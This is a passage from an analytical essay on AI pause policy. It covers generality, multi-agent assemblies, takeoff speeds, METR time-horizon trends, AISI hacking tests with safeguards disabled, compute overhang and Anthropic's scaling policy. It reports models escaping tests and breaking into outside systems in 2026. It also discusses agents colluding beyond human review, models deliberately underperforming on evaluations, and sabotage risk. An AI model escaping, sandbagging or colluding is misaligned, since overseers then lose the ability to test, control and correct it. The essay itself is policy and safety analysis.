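Aguirre counts compute more strictly than European law does. His total for a distilled model includes the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, and his total for several linked models includes the compute for all of them.

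Because regulators would need time to set up the tiers, Aguirre wants legislators to start with liability. Companies that build or run systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, and executives could face criminal penalties for gross negligence. A developer could qualify for ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably controllable. Judges could also halt dangerous training. These rules would give companies a reason to choose safer designs before detailed standards exist, but Aguirre accepts that liability cannot prevent large-scale disasters.

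The plan fits some dangers badly. An expert virology model could be narrow and passive and still help somebody make a weapon, so Aguirre would move it to a higher tier. That is sensible, but regulators would then need a list of dangerous subjects as well as the three properties.

### What generality adds to the danger

Aguirre first argues that generality makes it hard to foresee even what kinds of things a model can do. A chess program may find a move that no human foresaw, but it will only ever play chess. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it picked up many abilities that its trainers neither predicted nor intended. Testers can examine a model's translation, programming and chemistry and still miss a skill that nobody thought to test. Generality alone creates this problem, although an untested skill does little harm until the model is good at it.

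For the same reason, nobody can write a complete list of the harms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect a specialised agent to cause trouble mostly within its own field, while a general one can carry risks from one field to another or behave unexpectedly when used in ways its makers never considered. The difference is one of degree, since specialised systems can also have unintended uses. The makers of MegaSyn did not intend it to design chemical weapons, but a reviewer of a program that designs molecules could have thought of poisons. A reviewer of a general model would also have to consider fraud, hacking and the misuse of any other kind of mental work.

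The argument about jobs relies less on generality. Aguirre says companies want general AI because it can replace workers one for one. A tool that does half of somebody's tasks makes that person more productive, but a system that does all of them makes the person unnecessary. He cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and colleagues in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse once machines have taken over too many tasks. Generality helps a system take over the last few tasks in a job. However, a general system that needs constant direction or makes frequent mistakes replaces hardly anyone, and several specialised systems could divide a job between them.

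Replacing people throughout an organisation also removes those who might refuse to take part. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. An obedient and capable AI system could replace the team. Generality makes this easier because such a project needs several kinds of expertise, but the danger comes mostly from skill and obedience. Aguirre lists this danger among the risks of AI tools that his plan would allow.

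Of the three properties, generality is the one AI research needs least. A system that could only design, program and test AI models could still speed up the field. By 2017, researchers were using narrow programs to search for better network designs. The models that METR examined at Anthropic in October 2026 were general, and breadth probably helps, since research involves reading, planning and judging results as well as programming. A ban on general systems would therefore stop the AI systems that do research now, but it would not prevent somebody from building a specialised one.

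Generality alone is a weak reason to halt development, since even a small chatbot can be general while posing little danger. It matters much more in a system that is already capable and acts autonomously, because it makes the consequences of that capability and autonomy harder to foresee. This is a reason to require more evidence about such a system than about an equally capable specialized one.

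### The case for specialised systems

Another argument is that generality is a defect even where nobody fears catastrophe. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) criticises the EU's AI Act for restricting some specialised models more than general ones, and blames this on lobbying by large AI companies. The paper compares this to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on a patient's eye. Medical rules place more restrictions on less specialised doctors.

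The comparison is only partly fair, because the Act's high-risk rules depend on a system's intended use. A company that sold a general model as a device for diagnosing eye disease would face the same rules as the maker of a specialised model. The complaint is stronger when a patient asks an ordinary chatbot about an eye problem, since nobody sold the chatbot for that purpose. The delay to the high-risk rules weakens the complaint for now.

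Some of the paper's reasons for specialisation concern security. A general model needs training data from many sources, and the more varied the data, the harder it is to find and remove private or malicious material. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that models with more parameters are easier to corrupt through their training data. But that is an argument against size, and they acknowledge that a specialised system can have trillions of parameters.

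El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a better argument from engineering. Programmers divide a complicated system into modules, each with a defined job, so that they can test every module separately and give it only the access it needs. A module that translates text doesn't need the internet or a webcam, and without them a hacked translator can do less damage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want developers to specify what each module does well and what it cannot do safely. They present SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint, as an example to follow. Because it does only one thing, experts could study it thoroughly, and a vast amount of software now depends on it.

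El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss a statistical argument in favour of general models, Stein's paradox. Under standard assumptions, estimating three or more unrelated quantities jointly can give a smaller expected total error than estimating each one separately. This may help explain why models that learn from everything do so well. They reply that the result does not account for the extra computing required and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from.

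Specification works much better for a fingerprint function than for most of what people ask of AI. The paper concedes that nobody can fully specify how to draft an email, translate a text or moderate a discussion. For such tasks, its authors would specify who decides, much as a constitution says who may make and change the law rather than fixing the right punishment for each crime. Their definition of generality has a similar weakness. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many tasks, but they admit that one could describe the same model as running social media, translating posts or predicting the next word, so a regulator would have to decide how to describe tasks before counting them.

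The paper gives good reasons to prefer specialised systems where they do the job, especially in hospitals or power stations, where a failure has serious consequences. It does not propose a halt, and its arguments are too weak to justify one. A careful buyer can weigh most of the faults it finds in general models against the models' convenience.

### General ability from specialised parts

If governments pushed developers towards specialised AI, the result might not stay specialised. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that a large enough collection of AI services could together do everything people want from general AI. Some services would coordinate others, and some would build new ones. When a customer asked for something no existing service could do, the development services would interpret the request, suggest a design, then build and test it.

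Drexler used translation to show how a service can have broad knowledge and still perform only one task. A translation system benefits from knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but uses it only to translate. He concluded that a single agent with broad goals would add little value, and that developers would therefore have little incentive to build one.

Aguirre takes this as support for his plan. He cites Drexler's services as a way to build systems that are general and highly capable as a whole, though no single part comes close to that. People can also follow what passes between the parts, he says. But if specialised parts can add up to a general system, a ban on general models will not prevent such systems.

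Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general AI may well arrive in this way (*Distributional AGI Safety*, 2025). They give the example of a financial report that no single agent could write. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse the trends, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results. Businesses have a reason to build such groups because the best general model costs too much for most tasks.

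A group like this could become general without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues say that its abilities could build up slowly, or jump when somebody added a better coordinator. They would look for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many fields. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) adds that an operator can trigger the change just by improving how agents communicate and divide work. The individual agents would not change, so testing them separately would not detect it.

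Aguirre's rule covers these groups in principle, because it applies to whole systems and adds up the compute of linked models, but specialised models are often so small that the total stays low. Training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. If 1,000 specialised models were trained on 10²² operations each, they would total 10²⁵, a hundredth of the cap. Regulators would then have to rely on the three properties. They would also struggle to say who was responsible if a different company owned each agent and customers connected them.

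Tomašev and colleagues reply that a group of agents may be easier to control than a single model. Nobody can reliably interpret a large model's internal workings, but an operator can record the messages between agents, limit how fast they interact and stop the exchange if something looks wrong. They would also require every agent to have a registered owner. These controls work only if the agents stay inside a supervised market, and they acknowledge that agents might collude or send more requests than human reviewers could check. Drexler also warned that advanced services could help bad actors, or help somebody build the kind of dangerous agent he thought unnecessary.

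Drexler's argument therefore shows that people may not need a single general model to get general ability. Ability assembled from several systems might still be unsafe, and developers could use such assemblies to get round a ban that covered only individual models. For now that would be difficult, because the coordinator is usually a general model itself, as it was in *The Virtual Lab*, whose agents chose and ran protein-design programs. A limit on general models would also hold back these assemblies until somebody found a good coordinator that was not general. Tomašev and colleagues think agents might eventually manage without a central coordinator.

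### When the specialist is a modified generalist

The practical objection to the specialised path is that general models now do much of the work of specialised ones. Drexler wrote before it became common to train one large general model and adapt it to many tasks, which works because what a model learns in one subject often helps in another. Developers distilled some specialised models from larger general ones. In mathematics, the systems that reached gold-medal standard were general models. Even driving, a seemingly narrow task, requires considerable knowledge of the world when something unusual happens on the road. Stopping work on general models would therefore slow down work on many specialised ones too.

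The objection has limits. AlphaFold and the genome model Evo 2 were trained mostly on biological data, and chatbots contributed little to either. Developers could also keep adapting existing general models. Aguirre would let them train new ones below his caps, and suggests using half of a computing budget for general training and half for training on a few subjects. The resulting model might be better than any human at those subjects and nearly as good as a human at everything else.

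Such a hybrid would already be general and, in some areas, expert, so making it autonomous would take little work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 and a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, the same rating for generality, but they rate Claude higher for autonomy because it can carry out long sequences of actions by itself. They stress that the same underlying model can receive very different ratings depending on the tools and software around it. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

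A rule based on three properties has a serious problem if chatbots can easily be turned into agents. Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that somebody could easily make autonomous, so a strict regulator would put nearly every expert-level general model in the fourth tier, even one sold only as a chatbot. The test would then depend on generality and intelligence alone. A lenient regulator would judge the chatbot as sold, but a customer could turn it into an agent the next day. Aguirre suggests training models to be poor at planning, or surrounding them with software that has mathematically proven limits. Either might preserve the distinction between chatbots and agents, but deliberately weakening a model's planning would make it a less useful product.

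Whether AI stays specialised depends largely on what customers will pay for. Drexler expected specialised services to satisfy them, but Aguirre expects companies to pay far more to replace a worker than to buy that worker a tool. The market has so far moved in the direction Aguirre expects, with leading developers turning their general models into agents even though specialised services were available and often cheaper. Governments that wanted AI to stay specialised would have to keep checking how people connect and modify systems long after approving them.

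## Gradual and abrupt growth: what the record shows and when it says to stop

How often regulators would have to repeat such checks depends on how AI abilities grow. If each generation of models is slightly better than the last, last year's inspection is still a rough guide to this year's models, but after a sudden jump it might be worthless. The argument about pausing also depends on whether growth is gradual or sudden. People who expect gradual growth tend to think there will be time to stop later, while people who expect a jump want to stop before it.

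### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the shape of takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it would be gradual. His proposed test was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued, mostly on economic grounds, that because many people are looking for profitable improvements, someone will build a slightly worse but already very valuable AI system before anyone builds one that transforms the economy.

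Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the other side in a written debate with Christiano in 2021, citing human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and works in much the same way, yet only humans have been to the Moon, so a modest change in design can apparently greatly change what a mind can do. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting for the ability to build rockets and could leave large gains unused, whereas AI companies constantly search for useful abilities.

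Even gradual growth is fast in Tom Davidson's 2023 forecasting model, which belongs on Christiano's side of the dispute. In the model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and superintelligence follows roughly a year later.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made one prediction that can be compared directly, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. That favours Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is weak evidence from a single event that both thought unlikely. Christiano's economic test is still open. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years, but Yudkowsky had doubted that economic growth would provide much warning.

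### Jumps in older technologies and in test scores

The research group AI Impacts looked for large jumps in nearly 40 technological trends, such as the size of ships and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It counted a jump as large if it equalled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. Its results, published in 2020, include ten clear cases, among them the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Large jumps do happen, but they are unusual, and probably rarer than these results suggest, because the researchers chose some of the trends on the suspicion that they contained a jump.

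Whether there was a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons raised the energy per kilogram of explosive by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate would have, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar.

Language models have produced a similar dispute. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have, with little sign of them in between. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose that the answer to a sum has five digits and the model gets credit only if all five are right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

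*chance of a correct answer = p⁵.*

As *p* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. The model's grasp of arithmetic improved steadily, but the marking made the improvement look sudden. Du and colleagues replied in 2024 that on some tasks scores stay at chance and then climb even when the marking gives partial credit. Marking seems to explain many of the apparent jumps, though perhaps not all.

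However, the all-or-nothing score may be the right one for deciding whether to stop. An intruder who gets past nine of ten security controls has stolen nothing. If harm requires complete success, a steady improvement in skill can produce a sudden increase in harm, so a jump that results from all-or-nothing scoring can still reflect a real increase in danger.

### Time horizons

The most widely cited record of AI's growth uses time horizons, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore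 describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people.

In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At that pace the horizon grows by a factor of

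*2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10*

each year.

This looks like a trend that is getting steeper, with no obvious break. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had finished by then, and none had brought a very large jump. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, though METR has changed its tasks in the meantime. Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Pretraining loss has been falling faster in 2026 too.

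Even close observers find it hard to tell a jump from a steep trend while it is happening. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this forecast already seemed much too low, because a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. November's horizon of 27 hours was close to the original forecast, at least if the old and new tasks are comparable.

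The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias the reanalysis did not test, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

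Equal doublings of the time horizon also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that among tasks that take humans about two to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the smoothness in the time-horizon chart comes from measuring difficulty in hours of human work.

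A larger weakness is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need little background, so they resemble the work of a new contractor more than that of an experienced employee. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR tested judgement, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff did not find model-designed AI evaluations useful.

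*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. This is good evidence against reading a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do three days of anybody's job. It is weaker evidence of safety, because some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer, have a clear result that a model can check for itself.

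### A network that no model had beaten

Hacking is also where growth looks most abrupt. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take them over without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results for its hardest network so far, which has strong security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

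The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, so the results do not reflect what the public versions would do, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore measures what the models can do when nobody tries to stop them, and a defended company would be harder to break into.

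The difference between the same two generations looks smaller on graded tests. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on challenges at several levels, some involving real software and hardware. The table shows the results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* alongside those from the network test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
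| Irregular, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Irregular, complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| AISI's hardest network | 0% | 100% |

On most of these tests, the newer model scored two to four times as high as the older one. On the network test, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. The average of the six rows doesn't show this jump, only a rise from about 12% to 49%.

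Averages over steps or attempts hide sudden success. Long tasks behave like the five-digit sum. If an attack had 32 steps and a model had to get every one right the first time, raising its reliability on each step from 90% to 99% would raise its chance of finishing from 3% to 72%. An average over attempts can also hide complete successes. On an easier network of exactly 32 steps, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. It finished the whole attack in three of them, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps.

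An average over tasks has the same problem. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As the horizon lengthens, individual tasks keep moving from consistent failure to consistent success, and the curve doesn't show which will be next.

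The network result is therefore compatible with gradual growth in general ability. It could also reflect a real jump, because the institute tested only three models, all from one company, and nobody knows how a model between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would have done. The result does show that a model's failure on a test is poor evidence about how its successor will do. The institute spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

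The speed of the trend had already surprised the institute. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. Three months later it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that projection too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### Two invented examples

Suppose that AI advances in steps, and that society will tolerate at most a 1% chance of catastrophe at each step. In the gradual case, the first step carries a 0.1% risk, and the risk doubles with each later step. In the abrupt case, every step is safe until one that is certain to cause catastrophe. Nobody knows which step that is, but it is equally likely to be any of the first ten. If all the earlier steps were safe, the risk of step *k* is therefore 1 ÷ (11 − *k*).

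| Step | Risk, gradual case | Risk, abrupt case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 20% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 25% |

One should stop after step four in the gradual case, because step five would exceed the limit, but should not take even the first step in the abrupt case. In the abrupt case, unlike the gradual one, a good record is a reason for more worry, because each safe step leaves fewer steps where the danger could be.

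The abrupt case looks so dangerous partly because it assumes that one of the ten steps will cause a catastrophe. If the chance of that were only 5%, the first step would carry a risk of 0.5% and the tenth only slightly more, so one could take all ten. Expecting a jump therefore justifies stopping at once only if one also thinks it fairly likely that the jump is both near and disastrous.

So far the examples assume that people can stop the moment they decide to. Suppose instead that a step takes 3.6 months, the time in which the horizon doubles, and that arranging a halt takes 12 months. Then

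*12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 steps*

go by first. Someone who began arranging the halt after step four would see steps five, six and seven completed, with a combined risk of about 11%. In the abrupt case, three steps carry a risk of 30%.

To stop on time in the gradual case, one would have to start 12 months before the end of step four. That is 2.4 months into step one, when the risk is only a tenth of what society tolerates. If each step took a year, one could wait until the end of step three. The two versions have the same risk at each step and differ only in speed, so even gradual growth can be too fast for anyone to react to.

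Twelve months would be quick for a law, let alone a treaty. The United States took nearly three years to get from the disputed bird flu papers to the 2014 funding pause, long enough for more than nine steps at the current pace.

### Do warnings come, and does safety work keep up?

The usual argument for letting gradual growth continue is that it gives warnings. People can learn from the small failures of weaker systems before stronger ones are able to fail in large ways. The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026, which did limited damage, fit this description.

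Warnings help only if people can recognise them and act before the next few models arrive. Nobody in the examples can measure a risk of 0.8% directly. Testers can observe what a model does, but they have to guess the risk of disaster from that. Their tests also go out of date quickly. During the five months the UK institute spent building its network, a horizon doubling every 3.6 months would have grown by a factor of 2.6.

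The failures of weaker systems may also differ in kind from those of stronger ones. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview to expect a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. People check today's models partly by reading their work and seeing whether it is right. One way a phase shift could happen is for that work to become too difficult for them to judge, even if the models had improved by the same small amount as the year before. Irving thinks the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence might succeed, but he thinks nobody has a strong argument that they will.

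The second claim for gradual growth is that safety research keeps pace with it. Whether it does depends on two rates. Take the gradual example again, and suppose that safety work removes a quarter of the risk every 3.6 months. The risk now grows by a factor of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 per step, and one can continue to step six instead of step four. If developers also moved at half the speed, safety researchers would have twice as long for each step, and the growth factor would fall to

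*2 × 0.75² ≈ 1.13.*

Development could then continue to step 20, which would be 12 years away instead of less than two. The numbers are invented, but they show why gradual growth is a better argument for slowing down than for racing ahead or stopping completely. When safety work is nearly keeping up, a small change in pace makes a large difference.

The calculation assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate, however fast AI develops. If Nora Belrose is right that researchers need new models to learn from, slower AI development would slow their work too. The assumption that risk doubles with each step could also fail. If AI takes over AI research, the steps may become shorter. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of that research sooner, but thinks an accelerating cycle is "far from inevitable".

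### The missing stopping point

Gradual growth is also a problem because it offers no obvious place to stop. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a developer can always argue that the next one is acceptable because the previous one was and the difference is small. A developer who repeats this argument often enough can justify any level of capability.

Philosophers call this pattern the paradox of the heap. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then repeating this until one grain remains would still leave a heap, which is absurd. The mistake is to treat "almost no difference" as "no difference", since small differences add up. In the gradual example, no step more than doubles the risk, but step seven is 64 times as risky as step one.

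A vague boundary still leaves many clear cases. Nobody can name the exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous, and 51 kilometres an hour is hardly worse than 50, but in a town a limit of 50 is reasonable and a limit of 200 is not. Legislators choose a number from the doubtful range because drivers and police need one. A critic can fairly call the exact number arbitrary, but that does not make it arbitrary to have a limit, or make every limit as good as any other.

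The exact threshold matters less if risk grows gradually. If the risk doubles at each step, setting the threshold one step too late means tolerating a 1.6% risk instead of 0.8%, which is regrettable but not absurd. If risk grows abruptly, the same mistake could be catastrophic. People who expect a jump therefore most need a precise threshold, but they are also the least able to locate one.

If capabilities grow gradually, somebody has to set the line for pausing in advance. Once a company has a finished model that is barely over the line, it would clearly lose a lot by stopping, while the extra danger from that one model looks tiny. Stopping is even harder if a competitor has just crossed the same line.

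For a rule that halts training at a set time horizon, the choice of test matters more than the choice of number. Suppose the limit were 100 hours. An error of a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considered possible, amounts to 1.2 doublings, so the halt might come about four months too early or too late. A pause could still work with an error of that size. But the 33-fold gap that Naam reports between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the present pace. Two officials who agreed on "100 hours" but measured different kinds of work could order the halt that far apart.

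### Compute overhang

Many opponents of a pause argue that it could turn gradual growth into a jump, because when it ended, developers could start using the chips and methods that had built up.

A two-year halt on large training runs shows how big this overhang might be. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing fivefold a year, and the draft treaty discussed earlier assumes that better methods triple what a given amount of compute can do. If both trends continued in the background, the first run after the pause could be worth

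*5² × 3² = 225*

times the last run before it. If developers spent no more than before and research on methods also stopped, only cheaper chips would add to the overhang. At the estimated gain of 1.3 times a year, that makes 1.3² ≈ 1.7. The size of the jump therefore depends mostly on what the pause covers, and a narrow pause on training alone produces the largest one.

Even the factor of 225 would only return developers to the level they would have reached without a pause. But getting there in a single jump would be dangerous, because testers and the public would have had no intermediate models to get used to. In the gradual example, if a developer stopped after step four and then jumped straight to step seven, the risk would rise from 0.8% to 6.4%, unless safety work during the pause had lowered it.

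Supporters of a pause have three replies. Governments could raise the limit in stages when the pause ends, and a reader of Belrose's essay suggested a cap that doubles every year. A developer could also stop a large run partway through and test the unfinished model, so that growth was gradual even within an enormous run. Chip makers might build fewer factories if their customers could not train new models. This last reply is the least convincing, because companies would still buy chips to run existing models.

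Raising the limit in stages answers most of the objection, provided that governments can still enforce a limit when every developer wants to use its new chips. Critics have reason to doubt that governments could. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a short, voluntary pause with a fixed end date, such as the six-month pause proposed in 2023, and weaker against a permit system, which can be lifted gradually.

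### Now, near human level, or late

People who agree that some pause would be worthwhile disagree about when it should begin. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, want to stop as soon as possible. Their reasoning fits the abrupt example with a high chance of disaster. Their case is stronger because a halt takes time to arrange and because models have passed tests sooner than the testers expected.

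If development stops now, society gives up benefits during years when, on most estimates, the models would still have been safe. Developers have already passed several proposed stopping points without catastrophe, which is some evidence for the gradual view, although a run of safe steps would look exactly the same in the abrupt example.

Others would wait to pause until models are close to human level, when the models could also help with safety research. But models reach human level at different times in different abilities. By November 2026, models usually matched or beat the skilled professionals METR had tested on programming and optimisation, as Kinniment and colleagues report, but they were still worse than people at some tasks that need judgement. A rule that applied only once a model reached human level in everything would let through a model that was far above it in hacking. To work,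 the plan would have to specify particular abilities and how to test each one.

Bostrom would usually pause even later, and only briefly, before full deployment, an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favours haste because people die during any delay. He puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have prevented those deaths, a year's delay benefits people now living only if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

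That threshold is fairly easy to meet while the risk is high and safety work is going well. If the risk stood at 20% and a year's research cut it by a tenth, the gain would be two percentage points, enough to justify waiting. Once the risk had fallen below 8%, the same rate of progress would no longer justify another year. Bostrom also finds that people who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the centuries of extra life count for less while the risk of dying soon counts for nearly as much.

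Bostrom's model treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event. He acknowledges that it may be a continuous process of small advances and releases, but expects the same considerations to apply. With gradual growth, though, it becomes unclear when fast development should give way to a slow final stage. Companies release each model and use it to build the next, so there may be no final deployment to pause before. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during testing, before a late pause would have started.

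The three positions are closer in practice than they sound, because a halt takes time to arrange. Someone who wants to stop near human level, or just before deployment, needs inspectors, agreed tests and legal powers a year or more beforehand. At the current pace, that means having them in place when models' time horizons are a tenth as long as they will be at the halt. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, which is a reason to make these arrangements before they are needed urgently. The remaining disagreement is over whether development should continue in the meantime, and the answer depends on how likely one thinks the next few steps are to cause a disaster.

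## Company rules that stop a general model over one danger

Some AI companies have already set themselves rules of this kind. Their safety frameworks cover general-purpose models but restrict a model only when it gains a specific dangerous ability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or automating AI research. The developer must then add safeguards against that danger and, under the strictest rules, hold the model back until those safeguards work.

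### The case for a conditional pause

One participant in the September 2023 debate argued for this kind of pause rather than a ban on everything more powerful than GPT-4. Developers would have to stop improving a model once standard tests showed it might be dangerous, and could continue only with good evidence that the harm would not occur. One suggested test was whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running. Development would stop when the model could do, say, 80% of the necessary steps 80% of the time.

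A later pause gives safety researchers stronger models to study, which addresses much of Nora Belrose's objection. It might also last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would make more people willing to stop. Many opponents of a general halt would accept that nobody should build a system that tests show to be very dangerous, and no company would have to stop anything it was already doing. The participant conceded that such a rule is harder to explain than a simple ban and gives companies more details to manipulate.

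A reader agreed that it makes sense to pause as late as is safe, but saw no reason to think 2023 was too early. The reader expected AI to go very quickly from being a reliable assistant to being able to run a company. The participant replied that a conditional pause would fail if a model escaped during training or testing, or deliberately did badly on the tests. The participant thought the chance of either was negligible until a model could pass ten of the twelve tasks that METR, then called ARC Evals, had devised. The reader added that the pause could also fail if a test worked but came too late, because better methods would soon give other developers the same ability.

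Both accepted that the threshold should be set some way below the real danger. The reader then asked whether a wide enough margin would already have required a halt. An immediate pause is in effect a conditional pause with the widest possible margin, so they disagreed mainly about how wide the margin should be, which depends on how abruptly one expects abilities to grow.

Models did escape from tests in 2026. The participant had assumed that developers would have stopped at a much weaker model, so the escapes do not quite refute the participant. They are a better argument against that assumption. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, used the ability to replicate and adapt independently as a threshold for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level first chosen, did not need those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only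 calls for more testing.

### Anthropic's framework, step by step

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now in version 3.4, which took effect in July. It has four thresholds.

| Danger | A model reaches the threshold if it could | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use one | Filter requests, control access, look for ways round the filters, protect the weights |
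| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise governments |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and check all critical development work, and pursue ambitious security research |

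To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, Anthropic's staff weigh test results and other evidence in a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. In 2024, Anthropic gave up tests specified in advance because they might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

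The filters for known weapons must be at least as robust as the ones Anthropic first introduced for this purpose, and trusted users can get exemptions. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the filters. Protecting the weights matters because a thief could run a stolen model without filters.

Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. Each developer would have to make a strong argument that its model, whether used or stolen, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons, but says it "cannot commit" to following all its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

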